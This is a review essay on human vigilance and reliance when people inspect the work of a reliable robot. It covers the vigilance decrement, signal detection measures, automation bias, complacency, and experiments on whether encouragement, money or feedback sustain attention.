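# Effects of AI and Robot Encouragement on Human Vigilance and Reliance

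## What vigilance, reliance and encouragement are and how they are measured

Quality control of electronic components increasingly pairs a person with a robot. The robot marks defects on circuit boards, and a human inspector then checks the same boards for missed defects and mistaken marks. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, built a laboratory version of this job with a robot that rarely made mistakes. It is hard to stay attentive in such work because the inspector searches for hours for something that rarely appears, and the robot's reliability makes it tempting to approve boards without checking them carefully. A robot that could talk might occasionally praise the inspector, mention how a faulty board could affect a customer, or suggest another careful look. This encouragement might keep her attentive, or it might lead her to rely on the robot more.

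The inspector has a supervised task, in which a person monitors a machine or checks its output. In work watched by a robot, the robot encourages someone who does a task without its help. Studies of such work can test whether encouragement affects attention, but not whether it leads to overdependence, because the person has no machine output to depend on.

### Mackworth's clock

Vigilance means keeping attention on a task for a long time in order to detect rare events. Other fields use the word differently. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vigilance from arousal, alertness and sustained attention. It defines arousal as a bodily readiness to react and alertness as the psychological counterpart. Neither has a particular target, so an inspector can be wide awake and still fail at vigilance. Vigilance does have a target but requires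 few responses, as when driving on a long, straight highway with little traffic. The paper uses "sustained attention" for the more intense concentration that city driving requires at rush hour.

Research on vigilance began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He built a laboratory imitation of the job called the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants had to report the double jumps, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps. Detection fell steeply during the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance.

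This fall in detection, or the slowing of responses that often goes with it, is the vigilance decrement. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite one study in which detection dropped by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. The familiar curve describes groups better than individuals. Hemmerich and colleagues note that an individual's performance rarely follows it closely. Some newer tasks produce a decrement within about three minutes, but Shalev leaves open whether this is the same phenomenon as a loss over an hour. The results of a ten-minute experiment with an encouraging robot may therefore be a poor guide to performance over an eight-hour shift.

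The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that laboratory experiments themselves create the vigilance decrement by imposing a monitoring task that participants did not choose. Hemmerich and colleagues respond that similar failures occur in automated driving and military surveillance, though they grant that motivation in a laboratory does not closely reproduce motivation at work. They cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time.

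Mackworth also tried encouragement, and modern accounts of the result disagree. In one two-hour condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for telephone instructions. After an hour, a single message encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that detection rose sharply at that point, although waiting for the call had lowered performance overall. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned these participants to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and count the telephone call among the interruptions that reduced the decrement.

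The two accounts probably describe the same results under different labels. The call both broke the monotony and urged effort, so it is unclear which of these produced the effect. The same problem arises when a robot speaks during a dull shift. Telling the two effects apart would require comparing its encouragement with a neutral message delivered at the same time and in the same voice.

### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to report

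When an inspector checks a board that has a defect, reporting the defect is a hit and overlooking it is a miss. If the board has no defect, reporting one is a false alarm and passing the board is a correct rejection. Much vigilance research measures only the hit rate. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, to explain why this is misleading.

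The theory assumes that each board gives the inspector a certain amount of evidence for a defect. Defective boards give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some sound boards look worse than some defective ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of their standard deviation. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the inspector decides to report. If both distributions are normal with a spread of 1, sound boards average zero, and the criterion stands at k, then

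false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Hits can therefore rise for two unrelated reasons. The invented figures below concern 1,000 boards, of which 100 have a defect.

| Inspector | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (k) | Hits, of 100 defective boards | False alarms, of 900 sound boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
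| Before any message | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69 | 60 |
| After a message that makes her readier to report | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84 | 143 |
| After a message that sharpens her discrimination | 2.5 | 1.5 | 84 | 60 |

With either message, the inspector catches 15 more defects. In the middle row, however, she is no better at telling defective boards from sound ones. She reports more of everything, so 83 more sound boards are scrapped or reworked. A factory might accept that trade-off if a missed defect is costly enough, but her attention has not improved. Messages about the consequences of a miss are especially likely to have this effect, because they give people a good reason to report when in doubt.

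Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two studies from that year, one of which found a stricter criterion and the other a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people make almost no false alarms in many vigilance tasks. When people in these tasks adopt a stricter criterion, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, so the formulas give a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

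To test this, they asked participants to pick out words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, words for creatures without four legs, which invited false alarms. That group's sensitivity seemed to decline when the analysis pooled all the words, but held steady when it compared only targets and lures. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

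A person may also lapse, paying no attention to the display for a while, so that hits and false alarms both disappear. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe a recent move towards psychometric curves, which plot detection against signal strength. Someone who misses even the strongest signals has probably lapsed. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the first study to use the method found all three changes, but later studies found only stricter criteria and lapses to be robust. If that holds up, encouragement might help, because a person who has stopped looking, or stopped reporting doubtful cases, may still be able to see the signal.

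### Reliance, compliance and trust

Reliance means letting a machine's output or silence replace one's own check. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two often don't match. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review cases in which operators reported high trust in a machine but chose to work manually, and others in which operators with low trust used a poor machine anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's rated trust in an automated adviser and how often they followed it, which means that trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire showing that people come to like a friendly robot is therefore weak evidence that they check its work less.

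Compliance is acting on an alarm or a recommendation. The inspector complies when she acts on a red mark, and she may be tempted to rely on the robot when it leaves a board unmarked. Drnec and colleagues use the word reliance only for the second situation. The distinction is useful because different machine errors affect the two behaviours. Frequent misses lead people to monitor the machine more closely and so rely on it less, while false alarms make them slower to comply.

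*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* turns both into percentages:

compliance = bags the screener rejected after the aid reported a target ÷ all bags for which the aid reported a target

reliance = bags the screener passed after the aid reported no target ÷ all bags for which the aid reported no target

These ratios are easy to compute, but strictly they measure agreement with the aid. A screener who studies every image and finds that the aid was right gets the same score as one who accepts its answers without looking. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of these methods, notes that if a system is consistently reliable, relying on it completely would bring the team's performance to 100%. To distinguish the two screeners, an experimenter has to let the aid make mistakes or record directly whether people looked.

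### Errors that appear when the machine is wrong

Automation bias is using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing other information. It produces two kinds of error, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues given in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. The inspector makes an omission error when she passes a cracked capacitor that the robot left unmarked, and a commission error when she rejects a sound board because of a stray red square.

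People also miss things when they work without a machine, so measuring a machine's effect on omissions requires a comparison with unaided work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made that comparison with 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs in nine simulated cases with correct computer advice, incorrect advice or none. Correct advice reduced omission errors by 38.3% to 46.6% relative to no advice, and incorrect advice increased them by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the complexity of the case and on interruptions.

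Complacency means checking a machine less often or less thoroughly than its reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* identifies three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The norm is hard to set because it depends on the machine's reliability. A machine that errs once in 10,000 cases needs less checking than one that errs once in ten. Counting how often people look is also not enough to measure complacency. In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, people searched each board for just as long and uncovered as much of it with the robot as without it, but with the robot they found fewer of the defects it had missed.

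The harm from complacency shows up in the defects the machine misses. For example, imagine that a batch of boards contains 100 defects and the machine marks 90 of them. A person working alone would find 80, which is about the rate that Cymek and colleagues observed in people without a robot partner. An attentive person checking after the machine would keep up that rate and find 8 of the 10 defects it missed, so the team would find 98. A complacent checker would find 3 of the 10, so the team would find 93.

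Even the complacent team catches 13 more defects than the person alone, so a manager comparing the two would rightly conclude that the partnership helps. The overall scores of the attentive and complacent checkers differ by only 5 in 100, but of the 10 defects the machine missed, the attentive checker catches 8 and the complacent checker catches 3. Overreliance means relying on the machine when it is wrong and a check would have shown the error, so it can appear only in those 10 cases. Since even the attentive checker misses 2 of them, about 5 of the complacent checker's 7 misses are due to overreliance.

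The arithmetic is right only if the machine's missed defects are no harder to see than the rest, which may be false. Cymek and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same boards and comparing their detection of the same five defects. With only five defects, however, one lucky find moves a participant's score by 20 percentage points. Encouragement that doubled the complacent checker's catch from 3 to 6 would raise the team's total only from 93 to 96, and researchers who reported only totals could easily overlook that change. Researchers also need to count false alarms on unmarked boards, because a checker who reports every board as defective will catch all ten.

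### Kinds of encouragement

Encouragement is a message meant to raise a person's effort without giving information about the right answer. Praise expresses approval of the person or the work ("You are doing a great job"). An importance reminder says why the task matters or what harm a mistake could do ("These boards go into ventilators"). A goal reminder restates the aim ("We want to find every cracked capacitor today"), and a prompt to refocus asks for attention at that moment ("Take a fresh look at the next board"). Real messages often mix these types. Mackworth's telephone call comes closest to a prompt to refocus. His danger-zone warning combined an importance reminder with a forecast of more signals, which is information about the task. "Check the lower left corner" is not encouragement under this definition, because it directs the inspector towards the answer.

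Performance feedback, which vigilance researchers call knowledge of results, is information about how well someone has done. Al-Shargie and colleagues point out that it has both informational and motivational value. People who learn which of their reports were hits and which were false alarms also learn what a signal looks like, so they may improve even without trying harder. Praise also acts as feedback when it depends on performance. If the robot says "well done" only after a correct detection, the inspector can work out from its silence when she was wrong. An experimenter who wants to study encouragement alone has to give praise on a fixed schedule, though it may sound hollow after poor performance.

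Unlike rewards, such as money or points for each detection, encouragement does not change what the person gains from the work.

Studies also need to separate the effect of a robot's encouragement from the effect of its presence. Social facilitation is a change in performance caused by the presence of others, usually an improvement on easy or practised tasks. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's presence produced this effect much as a human's did. Comparing a talking robot with no robot would not separate the two effects, so a silent robot is a better comparison. If the robot also shares the work, its presence may instead lead to social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone.

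## Why encouragement might sustain attention or increase reliance

Whether a robot's encouragement can keep an inspector attentive depends on why her attention fails. If hours of searching have exhausted her, urging her on may only tire her faster. If she is bored, almost any voice might help. If daydreaming now seems more worthwhile than checking another board without defects, the robot has to make inspecting seem more worthwhile. Psychologists have defended versions of all three explanations, along with a fourth in which she gradually loses control over where her attention goes. Each theory has implications for whether encouragement should work, how long the benefit should last and how much strain it should cause, although none of them is about encouragement itself.

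### Exhaustion or boredom

According to the resource-depletion account, watching a sparse display for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than a person can replenish them. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more demanding tasks produced steeper vigilance decrements, and note that lack of sleep seems to make the problem worse. Grier et al. (2003) point out that vigilance tasks can be highly stressful and impose a heavy workload, which fits a loss of resources better than a loss of arousal.

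If this account is right, encouragement cannot restore the mental resources the inspector has used. It might persuade her to use what is left faster, so that her performance improves for a few minutes and then declines more quickly, under more strain. A break would help her more, as it helped Mackworth's participants.

Encouragement seems better suited to people who have run out of willpower, but there is little sign that this happens during a watch. Helton and Russell (2015), who take the resource perspective, attribute the vigilance decrement to a decline in specific executive resources, not a general loss of willpower. *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?* reports a direct test. One group typed a passage while leaving out every "e" and every space, which takes self-control, and another group typed it normally. Both then did the same 12-minute vigilance task.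 Accuracy fell and responses slowed in both groups, but the people who had exercised self-control did no worse and declined no faster. The typing may have been too easy to deplete anyone's self-control, so the result isn't conclusive.

A larger problem is that nobody has established what the resources are. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, observe that the brain's energy use stays remarkably constant whether a person is working or resting, which makes it hard to see how its energy could run out. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one proposal in which the resource is physical but used selectively. Certain brain cells store glycogen, an energy reserve that could support short bursts of demanding activity, and the brain might release it only when the task seems worthwhile. A well-timed message could then produce a brief recovery even in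 a tired inspector. This is still speculative, and Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers have yet to show that these reserves cause any part of the decrement.

Underload theories start instead from the observation that most vigilance tasks are dull. In these theories, bored people do the task mindlessly and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting findings that people sometimes do worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and that performance improves when the task becomes more varied or engaging. Supervising a machine may well cause this kind of boredom. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which participants monitored a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering. The participants' pupils shrank steadily, a sign of falling arousal, and they reported more mind-wandering by the end.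 Their reactions to occasional sounds also tended to slow.

A message helps a bored inspector by interrupting the monotony. A remark about the weather should therefore work about as well as praise, and neither should cause much strain. The benefit should fade as the messages become familiar, and a robot that keeps repeating a few phrases would eventually add to the monotony.

Exhaustion and boredom may both impair vigilance, at opposite ends of one scale. Some researchers think performance is best at a moderate level of arousal or mental load and declines above or below it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found a marked decrement under low and high load but none under moderate load, although later work has not always replicated it. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, report that the threat of an electric shock improved sustained attention, presumably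 by raising arousal, but they also associate very high arousal with distractibility. On this view, the same message, such as a reminder that a faulty board could kill a patient, might help a drowsy inspector but rattle one who is already under pressure.

### Deciding to stop and losing control

Neither exhaustion nor boredom explains very well why people choose to take on extra activities as a task goes on. *Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants did a sustained attention task and could switch on an irrelevant video lecture whenever they liked. The share watching it rose from about 18% at the start to 37% at the end, while the hit rate on the main task fell by 9% to 16%, depending on the condition. If participants were becoming mentally exhausted, they should have been less inclined to add a second activity. But they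 may have found the lecture restful, so the result does not rule out exhaustion.

Drody and colleagues prefer an explanation based on opportunity cost. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues proposed this theory in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). They argue that people can use their executive functions, which control other mental activity, for only a few tasks at once. Using them for inspection means giving up the next-best use, such as planning a holiday. The feeling of effort is the conscious result of comparing these costs and benefits, and it leads people to put less into the present task. The comparison need not be deliberate, so an inspector could find each board more tiresome than the last without deciding to stop caring.

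As a watch continues, carrying on tends to become less valuable and the alternatives more attractive. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort under simulated workday conditions, argues that when the reward is fixed, the balance between cost and reward gets steadily worse and people withdraw their effort. Encouragement should help if it makes the task seem more valuable, which a reminder of the task's importance does most directly. But a reminder at the start of a shift adds a fixed amount of value, and the growing appeal of the alternatives could later outweigh it. Repeating the message might not solve the problem. Chong and Baldwin note that rewards lose their value when people have had enough of them or can predict them, as they could with praise that arrives every ten minutes whatever the inspector does.

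According to Drody and colleagues, the benefit of motivation could last for the whole task and eliminate the vigilance decrement, make the decline more gradual, or vanish within about five minutes, as experimentally induced moods often do. The benefit of praise that works only by improving someone's mood would presumably fade as quickly. In Drody and colleagues' own experiments, motivation slowed the decline, but in one of them the motivation came from the prospect of leaving early, which is an incentive rather than encouragement. In other experiments with rewards, results have ranged from a brief improvement to no decrement.

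Working harder should cause less strain under this account than under the depletion account. Drody and colleagues cite the idea that people may find effort less unpleasant when they value the result, so an inspector who cares more about the boards might work harder without feeling worse.

Thomson and colleagues offered a different compromise in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. Their theory also takes the total amount of attention to be constant, but it treats mind-wandering as the mind's normal state. Keeping attention on the boards requires executive control, which weakens over time, so more and more attention goes to other thoughts until too little remains for the task. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* lists a further tenet of the theory, that thoughts can wander without any loss of performance as long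 as the task doesn't need a person's full attention. An inspector whose robot catches nearly everything could therefore daydream for hours with no visible harm until the robot missed a defect that was hard to see.

On this theory, goal reminders and prompts to refocus should be the most useful messages, because they bring attention back to the task. They should help more late in a watch, when control has weakened, than at the beginning. Each message should help only briefly, because the pull towards other thoughts never stops and the inspector would have to keep making an effort to resist it.

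How much more an encouraging message could help depends on why control weakens, and the theory is vague about this. Hemmerich and colleagues explain that, according to the theory, people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rare the targets are. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* similarly links the theory to falling motivation or effort. If control weakens for these reasons, reminding people that the task is important could act on the cause. If the capacity for control itself declines, a reminder can only call attention back for a while. The evidence that control declines at all is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues report a small correlation between the loss of vigilance and the loss of executive control over time, but also a study in which control did not decline. The paper on the typing experiment also treats its null result as evidence against the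 theory.

After more than 75 years of research, researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. In September 2026 Lupiáñez and colleagues concluded that no single theory accounts for it, and that attentional control, motivation, opportunity costs and mind-wandering probably all contribute. They regard recent studies as evidence that raising motivation and interest slows the decline in performance, but one of those studies supports a weaker conclusion. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 during a ten-minute online task, and afterwards rated how motivated they had been. Students who reported higher motivation showed a slower rise in mind-wandering and in the variability of their response times, but their accuracy did not fall significantly more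 slowly.

The researchers measured motivation but did not try to raise it, so they cannot show that it caused these differences. Students who felt they had done well may have remembered being more motivated. For an inspector, the lack of an effect on accuracy matters most, because encouragement that made her steadier and less distracted would be of little use if she still overlooked the same defects.

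### Effort when a machine shares the work

Theories of vigilance mostly concern people who watch alone. The inspector shares her boards with a robot, so her effort also depends on how much difference she thinks it makes. Karau and Williams (1993) addressed this problem in *Social Loafing*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies of people working in groups. Their collective effort model treats the motivation to work as a product:

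motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Expectancy is the belief that more effort will improve one's performance. Instrumentality is the belief that better performance will lead to an outcome, and valence is how much the person values that outcome. Because the model multiplies these three factors, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. An inspector may care deeply about patients on ventilators and be confident she can spot cracks, yet put in little effort if she believes the robot will catch them all anyway.

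In a group, the middle factor requires that the inspector's performance improve the team's performance, that the team's performance affect the outcome, and that she care about or share in that outcome. A capable partner weakens the first link. In the earlier example of 100 defects, an attentive inspector finds 80 alone but adds only 8 to the robot's 90, so the same effort adds a tenth as many detections. Karau and Williams found that people loafed more when they expected their co-workers to perform well, as this reasoning predicts.

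The weakness depends partly on how she looks at the job. If she thinks about the ten defects the robot missed, catching them depends entirely on her, because nobody else will. The model predicts less loafing when people see their own contribution as unique or indispensable. Common kinds of encouragement mostly affect the other factors.

| Kind of encouragement | What it could raise | How it could backfire |
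|---|---|---|
| Praise | Her belief that effort improves her performance | She may decide that her present effort is enough |
| Importance reminder | The value of the outcome | She may report more sound boards, or feel more strain |
| Goal reminder | The prominence of the outcome in her thoughts, and perhaps its value | If the robot says "we", she may expect it to make up for her lapses |
| Prompt to refocus | Her attention at that moment, with no lasting change in any factor | It may interrupt a search that was going well |

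A message such as "I miss some cracks, and nobody checks the boards after you" would strengthen the middle factor by giving her information about the robot's reliability. An experimenter therefore could not attribute the result to encouragement alone.

Under the model, a friendly robot could either reduce or increase loafing. The model predicts that people work harder in groups they value, so an inspector who feels that she and the robot are a team might take more care over their joint result. But if the robot's friendliness also makes it seem more competent, she will think her own checks matter less.

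### Complacency and trust

Even a well-motivated inspector has limited attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency by how people divide their attention. When other tasks compete with monitoring a machine, people pay less attention to the part it seems to handle well. This can be sensible, and it usually does no harm because the machine is usually right. But each uneventful hour makes the machine seem more dependable, so people check it less and notice fewer of its errors, which can increase their trust further. An obvious failure can break this cycle, at least for a while.

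On this account, encouragement could also help by leading the inspector to check more boards. She may then find an error she would otherwise have missed, and finding it could keep her cautious after the message's effect has worn off. If the robot is very reliable, though, she would find more sound boards through the extra checks, which could increase her confidence in the robot.

Parasuraman and Manzey also stress that people can look at information without taking it in. This may explain why Cymek and colleagues' participants found fewer of the defects the robot had missed, although they searched no less. Longer inspection times after an encouraging message therefore don't prove that attention has improved. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that practice doesn't cure complacency and that instructions don't prevent automation bias, which is another reason for caution about spoken reminders.

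Friendliness could strengthen the same cycle through trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People can base trust on what the machine has achieved, how it works, or what its designers meant it to do. They rely on analogies and feelings as well as careful reasoning, so a courteous voice can make a machine seem well-intentioned, and therefore dependable, even though courtesy is no evidence of a low error rate. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. If a friendly manner raises trust while reliability stays the same, someone whose trust was well calibrated will now trust the machine too much, though someone who had trusted it too little might become better calibrated.

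In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) argue that people expect machines to follow some of the conventions of human politeness, and that a machine's manners can affect trust separately from its reliability. Their examples of bad manners include interrupting people and pressing them for an answer. By this standard, a robot that keeps telling the inspector to concentrate may be rude, even if its words are kind, and could lose her trust. She might then check its work more carefully or start ignoring everything it says. She could also take "have another look" to mean that the robot is unsure about the board, and so search harder.

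Trusting a machine's intentions is different from believing it is accurate, just as people can like a colleague and still check all of their work. A robot's friendliness should increase reliance only if it makes the robot seem more accurate, or if the inspector feels that checking the robot's work would be impolite.

### When checking pays

A simple rule brings the arguments about effort and trust together. It is an illustration, not an established law of behaviour, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the inspector checks an unmarked board when

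p × h × V > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the robot has missed a defect on that board, and h is the chance that she would find the defect if she checked. V is the harm she thinks the defect would cause, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as V. The form of the rule follows a common assumption in research on mental effort. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* explains that recent theories treat the decision to exert effort as a cost-benefit analysis in which the expected effort reduces the value of the reward.

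Let p be 0.02, h 0.8, V 100 and c 1.2. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6, which is more than c, so she checks. If the robot's friendliness halves her estimate of p, the check is worth only 0.8 and she passes the board without looking. An importance reminder that raises V to 160 increases the value to 1.28, and she resumes checking. The last column of the table shows the results late in the shift if boredom or fatigue has raised c to 1.5.

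| Robot's manner | p | V | Value of a check | Does she check when c is 1.2? | Does she check when c is 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.02 | 100 | 1.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Friendly | 0.01 | 100 | 0.80 | No | No |
| Friendly, with an importance reminder | 0.01 | 160 | 1.28 | Yes | No |
| Neutral in tone, with an importance reminder | 0.02 | 160 | 2.56 | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, the friendly robot's reminder offsets the effect of its friendliness early in the shift but not late in it. A short experiment might therefore find no harm from a machine that would cause overreliance over a full day. Experimenters should also vary the warmth and the reminder separately, because if they compared only the silent robot with a friendly one that stressed the importance of the work, they would see the same behaviour early in the shift and might conclude that neither had any effect.

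The friendly robot only has to lower her estimate of p by a quarter to change her behaviour, because at the original values of h, V and c she stops checking once p falls below 0.015. If the robot still misses a defect on 2 boards in 100, the check is really worth 1.6 and she is relying on the robot too much. If it has improved and now misses a defect on only 1 board in 100, skipping the check is reasonable given how much she cares about a defect. The manufacturer may care far more. At a V of 500, a check would be worth 4 even with the better robot, and reminding her of the true cost of a failure would bring her decision closer to the one the manufacturer wants.

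A single message can also change several quantities at once. A robot that talks about patients' safety may seem especially conscientious, so that its reminder raises V to 160 but lowers p to 0.007. The check would then be worth about 0.9, and she would be less careful than she was with the silent robot. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people both how often they think the machine errs and how much the task matters to them.

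The rule unrealistically assumes that the inspector makes a decision about every board. After several hundred sound boards, she may pass the next one out of habit, without considering p or V. Her attention may also lapse without her choosing it. Esterman and Rothlein distinguish intentional from unintentional mind-wandering, and cite evidence that harder tasks reduce the intentional kind and increase the unintentional kind, although not all studies agree. An importance reminder could discourage an inspector from deliberately letting her thoughts drift. It is less clear that a reminder would reduce drifting she doesn't notice. A prompt at the right moment might be more useful for that, because it interrupts her.

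Checks also vary in thoroughness. If fatigue lowers h from 0.8 to 0.5, a check of the silent robot's board is worth 1.0, which is less than the original cost of 1.2. She might still look over the board and find little, and the rule would count this as a check. The rule also ignores false alarms, so it includes no penalty if an importance reminder makes her reject boards that have nothing wrong with them.

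## Experiments on feedback, rewards and observers in vigilance tasks without automation

Encouragement could improve an inspector's performance throughout a shift without changing how fast it declines, or it could slow the decline. Suppose her sensitivity (d′) normally falls from 3.0 to 2.2 during a shift. If encouragement changes this to a fall from 3.4 to 2.6, she does better, but the vigilance decrement is as large as before. If her sensitivity instead falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the decrement has almost disappeared. Her average is about the same in both cases, but she is more sensitive at the end of the shift in the second.

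Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, use this difference to test theories of the decrement. On the resource-depletion account, motivated people should perform better at first but decline as steeply as anyone else. If the supply of attention stays constant, as other accounts hold, motivation could also slow the decline. Researchers have looked for both patterns by offering people money, telling them their scores and putting observers in the room. Each of these resembles something an encouraging message might do, though none is quite the same as encouragement.

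### Money

Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, used a task in which photographs fade into one another about every 800 milliseconds. Participants press a key when they see a city (90% of the pictures) and don't press it when they see a mountain. In a 2014 study with the same task, Esterman's group offered each participant either no incentive or one of three: money for good performance, money with periodic updates on their winnings, or the chance to finish sooner. All three incentives raised sensitivity and made response times steadier, but sensitivity declined over the ten minutes at statistically indistinguishable rates in all four groups. Trach (2025) notes that later experiments have replicated the overall improvement.

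This seems to support the idea that attention runs out, but Esterman and colleagues suggested that the incentive may have been shrinking instead. If someone can win or lose $18 in small amounts over ten minutes, only about $1.80 is still at stake in the last minute, so daydreaming then costs less than it did at the start.

In the 2016 study, the researchers therefore compared two ways of risking the same $18. In the small-loss version, participants lost 25 cents each time they pressed the key for a mountain. In the large-loss version, they lost everything if they pressed it for one mountain with a green border. The researchers told participants this picture would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, so the full $18 was at stake throughout the period the researchers analysed. Each of the four experiments had 18 participants, who did the task twice.

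| Experiment | First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| 3 | One large loss | −0.033 | One large loss | +0.017 |

A drop in sensitivity of 0.08 per minute adds up to 0.8 over ten minutes, which is large given that average sensitivity was around 3. People who faced the large loss in their second session showed no significant decline in any of the three experiments. In experiment 1a, the difference between the two versions accounted for 24% of the variation in the rate of decline. When people faced the large loss in their first session, sensitivity fell steeply in experiment 1b but not significantly in experiment 3. Esterman and colleagues suspect that a steady incentive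 works reliably only once people have practised the task, because a new task makes extra demands on attention. With 18 people in each experiment, chance could also explain why the results of experiments 1b and 3 conflict.

The large loss is like a rare defect that could kill a patient in that either could occur at any moment and the stakes don't shrink over time. An importance reminder could draw an inspector's attention to such stakes. But Esterman's participants risked their own money and learned within minutes whether they had lost it, whereas an inspector may never hear what happened to a board she passed. The experiment shows that constant stakes can sustain sensitivity for ten minutes, but not that words can make the stakes feel as real as money does.

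Other researchers have offered money only after people had been working for some time. Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, describe an experiment by Reteig and colleagues in which participants were told after an hour of work that they could earn extra money by outperforming 65% of the others. Their performance partly recovered. Esterman and colleagues cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues that found a similar recovery after two hours. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, a study of brain activity during a long attention task, money improved accuracy and speed only when vigilance was already low.

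It is hard to see how people could recover without rest if they had used up their attention. These results also suggest that encouragement would help more late in a shift than at the beginning, if it works as money does. But the right moment may be hard to choose. Hanzal and colleagues had 34 people do an attention task for about 43 minutes, with a break after each block, and then offered half of them a chance to win £50. By then the participants felt more tired, but their performance had not declined, so there was no decrement for the prize to reverse. A robot that waited for the inspector to say she was tired might encourage her while she was still working well.

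### Scores after each block

Robison and colleagues gave people scores instead of money. Participants had to spot zeros among Ds and backward Ds, which appeared for 40 milliseconds each, at about one per second. One character in six was a zero, so targets were far more common than defects on a production line. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. One group then saw their accuracy for that block as a percentage, while the other saw only that the block had ended. Both groups had the same interruption, which avoids the ambiguity of Mackworth's telephone call.

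The first experiment had 595 participants and lasted nine minutes. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block in the group that saw no scores and by 0.03 in the group that did. Some of this difference arose because performance jumped after people saw their first score. Both groups declined from the second block to the last, by 0.50 standard deviations without scores and 0.27 with them. The second experiment had 99 participants and lasted twice as long. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without scores and 0.40 with them, so the feedback slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it.

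In both experiments, the people without scores also became more reluctant to report a zero over time. Feedback reduced both this shift in the criterion and the loss of sensitivity. With scores, an inspector who responded the same way would be better at telling defective boards from sound ones, and more willing to report a doubtful board, than without them.

The third experiment was meant to explain why feedback works. Robison and colleagues gave one group scores throughout an 18-minute task, a second group scores for only the first half, and a third group no scores. If scores mainly motivate people, the benefit should disappear when the scores stop, but if people learn from them to track their own performance, some of the benefit should last. With 281 participants, feedback had no effect on sensitivity or the criterion in either half of the task, so the results did not show which explanation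 was right.

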